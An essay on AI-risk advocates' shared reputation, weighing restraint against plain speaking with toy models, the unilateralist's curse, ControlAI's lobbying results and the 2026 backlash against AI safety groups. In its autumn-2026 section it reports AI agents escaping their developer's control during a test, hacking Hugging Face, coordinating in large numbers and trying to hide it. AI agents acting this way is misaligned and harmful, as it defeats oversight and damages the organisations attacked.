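The events of April 2026 fit his prediction better. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction risk. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Within two days police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, over a shooting at the house. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* nevertheless combined the two incidents under a headline about the doomers' "followers". According to The AI Daily Brief, the investor Marc Andreessen said that people who preach an apocalypse bear moral and legal responsibility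 for violence by their followers. *You can’t trust violence*, an advocate's reply, called this kind of blame a ridiculous double standard.

The Dossier and Andreessen weren't neutral. Their reaction confirms that opponents will use an outrage to discredit everyone who warns about AI, but it doesn't show whether an undecided official thought less of Geoffrey Hinton. Some people who aren't opponents also drew lessons from the violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) asked for calmer language for safety reasons, which would justify restraint even if nobody's reputation were at stake.

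Restraint can also damage the shared reputation. Transformer argues that the field avoided the public for years, which left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. The fishery-style models give this some support. If an audience's opinion follows the average of what it hears, and the careful advocates go quiet, the average gets worse even though nobody has become more careless. Leicht answers that he prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, not silence. One example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. If such a group blunders, fewer people will connect it with AI safety as a whole.

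### Support that looks bought

Leicht also worries that campaigners will make genuine public support look fake. In July 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike out a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. He credits opposition that looked spontaneous for the result, including from figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. PauseAI had also campaigned against the proposal, but its campaign was too small for the proposal's supporters to blame it for the opposition.

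Five thousand angry calls matter to a politician mainly as evidence of what other voters think. If that many people called unprompted, many more probably feel the same way. If a funded group recruited the callers, the evidence is much weaker, because the calls might have come even if hardly anyone else cared. Leicht fears that officials who once find organisers behind a wave of calls will distrust the next wave too. Citizens who had never heard of the organisers would then lose some of their influence. Passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous is usually called "astroturfing", and a campaign can be accused of it without having deceived anyone.

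Critics can point to plenty of money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. More recently, ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Sponsoring a video isn't astroturfing, but by September 2026 critics were accusing people who warned about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston found that several politicians had accepted the argument.

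So Leicht correctly predicted the line of attack. It is less clear how much the attack has damaged advocates' credibility, or whether they could have avoided it by campaigning less, since most of the money The Philadelphia Inquirer described went to the quiet, elite-focused work that Leicht wants to protect. In a later essay, *The Flood*, he warned that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" could ruin the whole subject, and noted that conspicuous spending by the AI industry had already led candidates to stop commenting on AI. But those candidates may simply have feared a well-funded opponent, rather than doubted that voters were sincere.

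### Opinions about everything else

Advocates may also lose trust by making statements unrelated to AI. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect the asteroid, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the threat can be if she has attention to spare, and will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

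The essay accepts that people who want governments to regulate computing power or sign treaties have to be political. It objects to "hobby politics", meaning opinions about housing, immigration or the Middle East that do nothing to reduce the risk from AI. Each opinion puts off some listeners who disagree with it, and the speaker loses credibility "that you share with the rest of the movement". In the economic models, members damage the group's reputation by supplying something bad. On the essay's view, they can also damage it by saying something true, so the objection goes further than a complaint about exaggeration.

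The essay's main evidence is climate change. Saving the planet for our children is about as universal a message as campaigners could have chosen, but the issue still became partisan in the United States. The essay blames fossil-fuel companies, which spent decades presenting it as a pet cause of the left, and activists who took positions on every other cause. It also blames the proposed remedies for resembling what the left already wanted. Republicans who might have been persuaded concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

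Industry spending and the nature of the remedies might have polarised the issue on their own, however disciplined the activists had been. The comparison therefore shows that a universal message doesn't protect a cause, but it doesn't show how much the activists' other opinions harmed it. One commenter also found the left–right story too simple, and pointed out that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action.

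Another reader tested the argument against two activists. Greta Thunberg once presented climate change as close to an existential threat, and to this reader she now seems to have dropped it. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, posts about everything from child development to Palestine, yet the reader has never doubted that he takes climate change seriously. The essay's author replied that Stallman had still repeatedly alienated people for no benefit. The example weakens the asteroid analogy, because Stallman's other causes don't make him look insincere, but it doesn't address the simpler problem that people stop listening to someone they find annoying.

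The hardest objection to answer is that advocates can't follow a rule against second causes until they agree on which causes are separate from AI safety. One reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but most likely by first giving a few people extreme power over the rest. This reader therefore regards campaigning against concentrated power as AI safety work, and thinks a movement that avoids the subject to look non-partisan leaves out the main danger.

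### Quiet years

In 2023, as famous scientists and company heads signed statements about extinction and governments began to respond, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. He thought AI capable of such a catastrophe was probably more than ten years away, but press coverage made it sound much closer. By 2028, he feared, politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue might have seen great benefits from AI and some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The period of real danger might be just beginning then, and leaders would be harder to convince a second time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, has since warned of a similar "boy-who-cried wolf situation" if people keep announcing that human-level AI is near.

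Advocates can lose credibility even when nobody exaggerates. An advocate who sincerely sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years should expect nothing to happen nine times out of ten. How much credibility the advocate then loses depends on what the audience thought it heard. Suppose a legislator starts out thinking it equally likely that the advocate is right and that there is no risk at all. Five years without a catastrophe should lower her trust in the advocate from 50% to 47% if she heard "10%", but to 9% if she heard "90%". If she can't tell advocates apart and remembers only the boldest number, the careful ones lose as much trust as the person who said it.

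Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it could easily take more than a decade. He also advised them not to antagonise researchers who work on AI's present harms, since those researchers might well be the ones who looked right. Some readers replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the warnings foolish. Others answered that people who enjoy a useful technology and see no disaster will conclude that it's harmless. David Sacks has already declared the doomers wrong, though Ó hÉigeartaigh's test date is still more than a year away.

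### How people with the same goal can still do too much

Free-riding stops being a problem if members care about one another's success as much as their own. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a different problem that remains even when they do.

Several advocates may all want what is best for the cause but disagree about whether it would help to predict publicly that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Any of them could make the prediction, so it will be made if even one thinks it would help, however many of the others hold back. The decision therefore falls to whoever rates the statement most highly. A related problem at auctions is the "winner's curse", in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, an American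 magazine that worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. The few governments that knew the secret had each decided to keep it, but the magazine's staff believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

To put numbers on the curse, let V be a statement's true value to the cause. Each advocate estimates V with a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the statement is harmful, with V = −1.

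1. An advocate wrongly thinks the statement would help if their error is greater than 1. The probability of this, p, is 16%.
2. The advocate stays silent with probability 1 − p, or 84%.
3. If N advocates judge independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody makes the statement is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

P is 58% with five advocates and 97% with twenty. None of the advocates is selfish or biased, and their average estimate tends to be about right. The damage comes from the most favourable estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows.

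People who warn about AI don't judge independently, though. They read the same few writers and argue with each other online. If half of the variance in each advocate's error comes from a shared source, any two advocates' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that somebody makes the harmful statement is then lower, but still high.

| Number of advocates | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared |
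|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

Many people can make the same mistake together and take their agreement as reassurance. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this point about a population that gets its opinions from one guru, where an action can seem to have broad support when only one person has thought about it.

The model also assumes that one person's statement is enough to have an effect. That is true of revealing a secret, which can't be undone, but most alarming predictions by obscure volunteers go unnoticed. The assumption fits better when a journalist or an opponent wants to spread the remark, as with John Sherman's comment about burning down AI labs. In the model, a statement has the same value whoever makes it, and repeating it does no extra harm. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about single dramatic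 acts than about the general tone of AI warnings.

Finally, the advocates in the model act on their own estimates without asking why nobody else has spoken. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works out what more thoughtful people would do. One of them might reason, "My choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, and in that case they have probably seen a problem that I missed."

Suppose fifteen advocates are considering a statement that is as likely to be helpful as harmful, and each has a 75% chance of judging correctly which it is. If they simply follow their own judgement and the statement is harmful, there is a 99% chance that somebody makes it. If they all reason in the more thoughtful way, each advocate who thinks the statement is helpful makes it only about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody makes a harmful statement then falls to 43%, but there is an 18% chance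 that nobody makes a helpful one. The advocates would still do far better to talk to each other first.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour restraint. Many advances began with dissenters whom most contemporaries opposed. If Daniel Ellsberg had polled everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers before he leaked that secret history of the Vietnam War, most would presumably have opposed the leak. But people may remember dissenters who turned out to be right better than those who did harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that dissenters already risk losing friends, funding and promotions. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may instinctively conform by about the right amount to offset the curse.

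These pressures probably vary a lot among people who warn about AI. A researcher paid by one of the field's few large funders has strong reasons not to embarrass that funder, while a member of Stop AI, which is hostile to much of the field, has hardly any. Appeals for restraint will therefore probably most affect people who are already cautious.

### Who decides what is extreme

Anyone who asks advocates to avoid extreme claims needs a way to tell which claims are extreme. Pinker counts Scott Alexander as a believer in AI doom because of Alexander's estimate of the risk. But Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to AI companies. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. An advocate who tells a legislator that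 the chance is 10% may sound like an extremist, even though the typical researcher's estimate is at least that high.

People who work in policy can misjudge what politicians will find extreme. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026), who designed ControlAI's lobbying plan, recalls that many experts thought its subject was too extreme. The campaign later won the support of 112 UK lawmakers. Supporting a campaign commits a lawmaker to little, so this doesn't show how they would vote, but it does suggest that the experts were too pessimistic about whether lawmakers would listen.

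The public may react differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. That is a good reason to begin a leaflet with something else, but it isn't evidence that talking about extinction reduces anyone's credibility, because people can believe a warning and still not act on it.

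An extreme claim may also be true. Its truth doesn't protect the people who make it, since audiences judge a warning by what they find believable at the time, but it does affect how much a good reputation is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blunt talk about extinction lowers the chance of modest safety rules from 40% to 20%, because officials stop trusting the experts who propose them. Suppose it also raises the chance of an international halt to the most dangerous AI development from 1% to 3%.

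If the risk of extinction is 10%, modest rules might cut it by 5 percentage points and a halt by 9. Blunt talk then adds 1 point of risk by making the rules less likely and removes only about 0.2 by making a halt more likely, so restraint is better. If the risk is 95%, modest rules might cut it by only 1 point and a halt by 80. Blunt talk then adds 0.2 points of risk and removes 1.6, so it is better than restraint. Two advocates could agree about how legislators react and still disagree about whether to speak bluntly, because only one of them thinks the modest rules would work.

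## The case for speaking plainly

Advocates who reject calls for restraint make two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that people should say what they think about AI, because listeners notice hedging and distrust it. The other is that a movement benefits from having some members with extreme demands, because they make everyone else look reasonable. A person can accept either argument without the other. A scientist who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can say so bluntly, and a campaigner can demand a ban on AI as an opening bid without believing that the world needs one.

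### Why hedging might backfire

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. Someone who mentions extinction with obvious embarrassment teaches the audience that believing in it is embarrassing. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry and could start in as little as three years.

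His main evidence is the response he and Yudkowsky got when they asked people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which doesn't soften its message. He recalls that they approached seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they reached through friends of friends, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well.

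Seven people is a tiny sample, and Soares chose them himself. He also reports that few of the celebrities he emailed out of the blue replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would yet do so in public. So the endorsements are good evidence that senior people don't automatically dismiss an author for making a blunt claim. They don't show whether a hedged book would have done worse, or whether the blunt one changed anybody's opinion of other advocates.

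Soares also thinks that hedging does harm. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required, roughly, that AI companies file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk explicitly about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, one of them concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that Senator Ted Cruz had attacked AI regulation for helping China, and J.D. Vance for protecting big technology companies from competitors. Neither seemed to realise that anyone was trying to prevent extinction. People who thought everyone was about to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so a listener who notices the mismatch will look for another motive.

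Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed in the comments. He thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. They therefore disagree less about SB 1047's chances than about whether an honest bill is worth having even if it fails. Soares also admits that he and his friend each took the veto as support for what they already believed.

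Gabriel Alfour and the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy had already made the point in moral terms in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They describe an advocate who wants AI progress to stop, decides that this is infeasible, and mentions only feasible policies so that people will take him seriously. They call this lying, even if he never says anything false, because he predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They also call it "a terrible strategy". When many advocates privately want AI progress to stop and none says so, their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, which gives each of them another reason to keep quiet.

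Concealment is a bad strategy if people are likely to see through it. Many advocates have published their estimates of the risk, so a curious official can easily compare them with a mild briefing. Soares worries about exasperating officials who hear only about bioweapons one year and are told the next that everyone is going to die. Opponents also watch how advocates choose their messages. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* cites a British test in which messages about warfare and environmental damage worked better than messages about extinction, and tells readers to expect "a flood of messages" on those subjects. Critics can use such tests to cast doubt on every advocate who raises those worries, including those who are sincere.

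Hiding one's views can therefore damage a shared reputation in the same way as exaggerating them. An organisation that plays down its views gets the meeting with an official, but if the official later finds out, he or she may wonder what all the other organisations are hiding.

### Blunt briefings in parliament

ControlAI has tried plain speaking on a larger scale. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) writes that his organisation tells lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words" and that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives a fuller count. By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months and more than 160 meetings, about three full-time staff had collected signatures from 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. Of the lawmakers who didn't already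 support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

ControlAI's campaign was compared with eight others. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, has gained the support of about 45 parliamentarians a year, compared with ControlAI's annual rate of 94. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. That is nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI signed up in sixteen months, but most of the public already wanted a referendum when the Pledge began.

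The statement that lawmakers sign is milder than the briefing. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign all of this without believing that extinction is likely. One critic of Alfour's essay looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Nobody gave similar lawmakers a hedged briefing for comparison, so we can't tell how many of them signed because ControlAI was blunt. But a success rate near one in two makes it hard to argue that mentioning extinction usually ends the conversation.

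### Being frank without being extreme

Soares's advice doesn't require anyone to share his beliefs. One commenter on his essay doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but strongly agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their concerns. The commenter's own view, that the risk is real and society should do more about it, can be stated just as firmly. As an example of a courageous statement from someone with a different strategy, Soares describes an AI developer who says that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building the technology because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares is also happy for advocates to be polite, and to tell a senator that they can work together on other things even if they disagree about extinction. A commenter who disputed parts of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* also thought that people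 and organisations should state their views on AI risk clearly.

Shlegeris agrees about shame but thinks it's a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience finds it strange. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and may not feel free to voice their doubts. He tries to state his concerns plainly while signalling which ones he expects people to question.

If everyone were candid, legislators would hear many opinions milder than Soares's. One commenter, speaking for people who put the risk at around 25%, said they couldn't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. The commenter compared such an announcement to the Iranian leftists' confident demand for an end to the Shah's regime, made without knowing what would follow. This variety of opinion could help with the shared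 reputation problem, because advocates are easier to tell apart when each gives their real estimate than when they all talk vaguely about "serious risks".

### How radicals might help moderates

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued for public advocacy in 2023, when many people in AI safety feared that campaigners would embarrass the experts. She expected campaigners to help the experts instead. She pointed out that in animal welfare, one group can celebrate the meat company Tyson's investment in a start-up while another campaigns against Tyson. *Explaining the Joke*, a later essay by a PauseAI organiser, summarises her argument that fringe groups shift the "Overton window", the range of opinions that society treats as acceptable, and so give moderates "more room to work". PauseAI keeps its protests legal, so in this argument it is radical because of its policy demand.

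A radical demand can make a moderate one look mild by contrast. Suppose an official judges each proposal against the others she has heard. If the strictest is a law requiring annual safety reports, its supporters look like the extremists. Once campaigners demand a worldwide halt to AI development, annual reports seem mild, although nobody has given her a new reason to support them.

The contrast works only if she can tell the two groups apart. If she can't, she may see the reports as a first step towards the halt and trust the people proposing them less. Leicht thinks people can't tell which AI safety faction a proposal comes from.

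In agenda-setting, a campaign makes people worry, which puts pressure on officials to act. The officials then look to people they trust for workable proposals, which moderates can supply. They don't have to like the radicals or even believe them, as long as they notice the subject.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites evidence that campaigns have put civil rights, climate change and gun rights on the political agenda. But it recommends talking about concrete harms instead of catastrophe, so an advocate can accept that campaigns shape the agenda without wanting more warnings of extinction. Supporters of a pause add that campaigners have to start early. In *Explaining the Joke*, an organiser expects the public's reaction to an AI disaster to depend on which explanations and policies are already familiar. PauseAI similarly argues that its movement needs funding now because it can't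 be built in the few weeks when politicians might suddenly be willing to act.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may be an example. In September 2026, three senators were drafting a bipartisan AI safety bill, and people with knowledge of the negotiations said that his warning of extinction was the main motive for it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. One of the senators, Cruz, was by then working on what he described as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". So an extreme claim seems to have led established politicians to work on a narrower law, as the mechanism predicts.

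Coxon may not deserve all the credit, because there had been several recent AI security incidents and OpenAI was also lobbying Congress to act. The episode is also weak evidence for disruptive protest, because he made his radical claim in a respectable way, by resigning from a well-known company. And the senators responded to his warning about extinction with a bill about the kind of danger that Soares accuses timid advocates of raising instead.

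While the senators worked on their draft, Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. An AI company that dislikes both bills might support the milder one to avoid the ban.

To see when it would, suppose that the mild rules would cost the company 2 units and a ban would cost it 10 (the numbers are invented). Let p be the chance of a ban if the company fights the rules, and q the chance if it accepts them. Fighting costs it 10p on average, and accepting costs 2 + 10q. It should accept if

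p − q > 0.2

If a ban has only a 5% chance of passing, the company can safely fight both bills. If the chance is 40% but the radicals would campaign just as successfully after the mild rules passed, the company gains nothing by accepting those rules. To help in this way, radicals need enough power to make the ban a real threat, and some of their supporters must be willing to stop campaigning once the mild rules pass. Helping through contrast or agenda-setting requires much less.

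*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that politicians should seriously consider a pause even if they choose something else. An advocate who demanded a pause only to get politicians to consider it would break the rule of candour. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* criticises people who say less than they believe, hoping to shift public opinion first and tell the whole truth later. The same criticism applies to people who ask for more than they want so that someone else will look moderate. It does not apply to Elmore, because she does want a pause.

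Opinions have moved. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls AI safety experts in Berkeley telling her that a pause was nearly impossible and that extinction was too "weird" to build a mass movement around. About three years later, in 2026, the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". Shlegeris had argued in 2025 that such changes in Washington came almost entirely from improvements in AI. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and gave much of the credit to blunt advocates who had spent years showing people evidence and arguments. AI improved and the campaigns grew over the same period, so the trend fits both explanations.

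### How audiences keep advocates accurate

Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, worries less about how radicals look than about how campaigning affects their thinking. He uses "radicals" for people who push for costly restrictions such as a pause, and "moderates" for people like himself who look for cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt. Most of the people he tries to persuade work at those companies and know the subject well, so they notice when he bluffs or when part of his argument is weak. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less and whose attention is hard to get. He thinks people who spend their days working out how to get that attention often become careless about what is true.

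In Tirole's model, opportunists stay honest because somebody might catch them, and an expert audience catches far more than a general one. Sincere people need correction too, because a campaigner who believes everything she says can still repeat the same mistake for years if none of her listeners can spot it. Candour alone therefore doesn't protect a group's shared reputation.

Yudkowsky answered that moderates are biased too, because they are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". He cited what he considered an absurd report, written at the field's main funder, that gave 2050 as its median date for AI that would transform the world. Other commenters pointed out that the report's range was wide, with roughly a 25% chance by 2040, and that moderate strategies don't require moderate beliefs. Another commenter observed that company staff correct an outsider's errors based on their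 own assumptions about what is realistic. Someone who needs their cooperation may gradually adopt those assumptions.

Shlegeris concedes some of this. He thinks working inside an AI company carries a substantial risk of distorting people's judgement, and he doesn't claim that moderates have the better strategy overall. He also shares many of his harsher opinions only in private. That may work well for him, but if other moderates do the same, some of the best-informed people will be the least frank in public.

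### When attention is scarcer than credibility

Alfour thinks advocates are much shorter of attention than of credibility, the resource that the fishery comparison assumes they are in danger of using up. He says that influencing a lawmaker takes four steps (attention, information, persuasion and action) and that persuasion is the easiest, since people already want to stay alive. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have never heard of superintelligence. Reaching the public is hard too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

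A commenter on Soares's essay said that either approach can fail. Bold advocates may get plenty of attention but lose the argument amid ridicule, while cautious ones may convince everyone who listens but find that politicians are too busy to listen.

Suppose a legislature has 100 members, of whom 5 have heard the case about AI risk, and 60% of those who hear it believe it. That makes 3 believers. A blunt campaign brings the case to 5 more members, but makes the advocates less credible, so that only 45% of those who have heard it now believe it. There are then 4.5 believers on average, and the campaign has helped. If 60 members had already heard the case, the same campaign would raise that number to 65 and cut the believers from 36 to about 29. In general, if a campaign increases the audience by a fraction a and reduces credibility by a fraction c, it helps when

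(1 + a)(1 − c) > 1

A campaign that doubles the audience can lose up to half of its credibility without ending up worse off, but if it only raises the audience from 60 to 65, the limit is less than 8%.

By this reasoning, bluntness could have been right when a legislature had never discussed AI risk and wrong a few years later. Senators were drafting bills about catastrophic AI risk in late 2026, so the subject was clearly getting more attention in Washington than it had in 2023. This weakens the case for shocking people into listening but doesn't affect the case for honesty.

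The result also depends on how long each effect lasts. If the 5 new listeners lose interest after a month but credibility stays at 45%, the campaign gains 1.5 believers for that month and then leaves the group 0.75 believers below where it started. Two more months of damaged credibility would cancel the gain. If the new listeners stay informed, as Alfour hopes a lawmaker will after a proper briefing, the gain lasts.

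Shared attention also changes the incentives. In the earlier example of ten organisations, one made an inflated claim, gained 3 units of attention for itself and cost each of the ten 1 unit of credibility. Now suppose that the headlines also bring each of the ten 1.5 units of attention, because journalists and officials start calling everybody who works on AI risk. The bold organisation ends up 3.5 units ahead and each of the others gains 0.5, so the ten together are 8 ahead instead of 7 behind. (They break even if the shared attention is worth 0.7 to each.)

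Traceability discouraged harmful exaggeration in the original example, but here it can discourage organisations from speaking up. If the audience blames only the organisation that spoke, that organisation loses all 10 units of credibility and ends up 5.5 worse off, while the other nine gain 13.5 between them. The group still gains 8 overall, but a self-interested organisation would keep quiet and hope another spoke up. It would speak only if it valued the others' gains at least 41% as much as its own.

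The free-riders in this case are the cautious organisations, which benefit from attention that others attract. A technical researcher commenting on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* describes behaviour that would fit this pattern, saying that the policy professionals they meet are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. The researcher warns that people who never voice an opinion on their way to power will find that nobody listens to them when they get there.

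## Whether the bad name comes from opponents or from the advocates' own record

Advocates who call for restraint and those who call for plain speaking both assume that their own conduct largely decides what people think of them. But companies and politicians who oppose AI regulation gain when the public distrusts the people asking for it, so they may attack advocates however well those advocates behave. Other critics have no such interest and still find the warnings unconvincing or self-serving, which suggests that advocates have earned at least part of their bad name. Evidence for both explanations emerged in autumn 2026.

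### A resignation and a backlash

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. According to Futrelle, independent researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack together and tried to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta admitted that their agents had also broken into other companies' systems.

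Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Evan Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the next day that this was "not unreasonable".

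Within days, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that the subject's importance to the American public had grown more in a week than in the previous year.

The Trump administration then began attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", the White House shared the post, and Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets such attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Effective altruists are an easy target because they tend to lean left (70% of those surveyed in 2024 did) and some have argued for open borders.

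Opponents also attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) complained that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets over half its funding from the federal government. It also compared the AI safety field to the "censorship industry", its name for the experts who fought online disinformation. The complaints about METR concern its politics and connections, not the quality of its tests.

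### What a count of hostile posts can show

In the weeks after Coxon resigned, Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to gather more than 10,000 posts on X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the same story and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law could do the work of new regulation. Versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, but each spiked immediately after the resignation.

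He ties many of the busiest accounts to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three political groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. But he found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics were on the left. One of them, Jim Stewartson, dismisses safety fears as industry hype, and an AI company would be unlikely to pay for that message.

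Johnston has a side in this dispute, since he works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates the AI industry and publishes Model Republic. But he concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

His method can't show that the accounts coordinated. They were all reacting to the same news, and people who share an opinion often post it at the same time without consulting each other. Some of the spike would have happened without any coordination. Suppose 5% of posts about AI safety are hostile, with 1,000 such posts on an ordinary day and 40,000 on the day after a famous resignation. The number of hostile posts rises from 50 to 2,000 although the public mood hasn't changed. To detect a campaign, a researcher would need to know whether the hostile *share* rose, and whether it rose more among accounts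 with industry ties than among the rest. A search for accounts that promote the attacks also doesn't measure how common those attacks were on X as a whole.

A count of posts also can't show how many people changed their minds. Johnston thinks the campaign is working in many ways, and points out that politicians have adopted its arguments. Forlini suggests that it may have backfired, because anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since it began. She cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But one poll can't establish a trend, and this one measured fear of AI, not trust in the people who warn about it. Someone can fear AI and still think that "doomers" are cranks or paid agents.

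The accused groups have responded to earlier reports of this kind. In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Encode, the youth organisation, for comment on an AI bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen was a bot and that his site was AI-generated and attacking critics of the industry. It also found links between the site and a political consultancy that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship.

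OpenAI says it has given no money or other support to the super PAC Leading the Future. Its president, Greg Brockman, donated $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal matter. Obsolete reports that people in Washington rarely accept the distinction. The director of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI still denied being one.

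### Opponents who supply their own extremist

The attacks began well before Coxon resigned. Fortune (2025) reported David Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" from effective altruists had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that we can't infer the money's effect from the comparison. More recently, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that over 80 influencers had probably taken money for more than a year to promote mostly pro-industry articles. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers".

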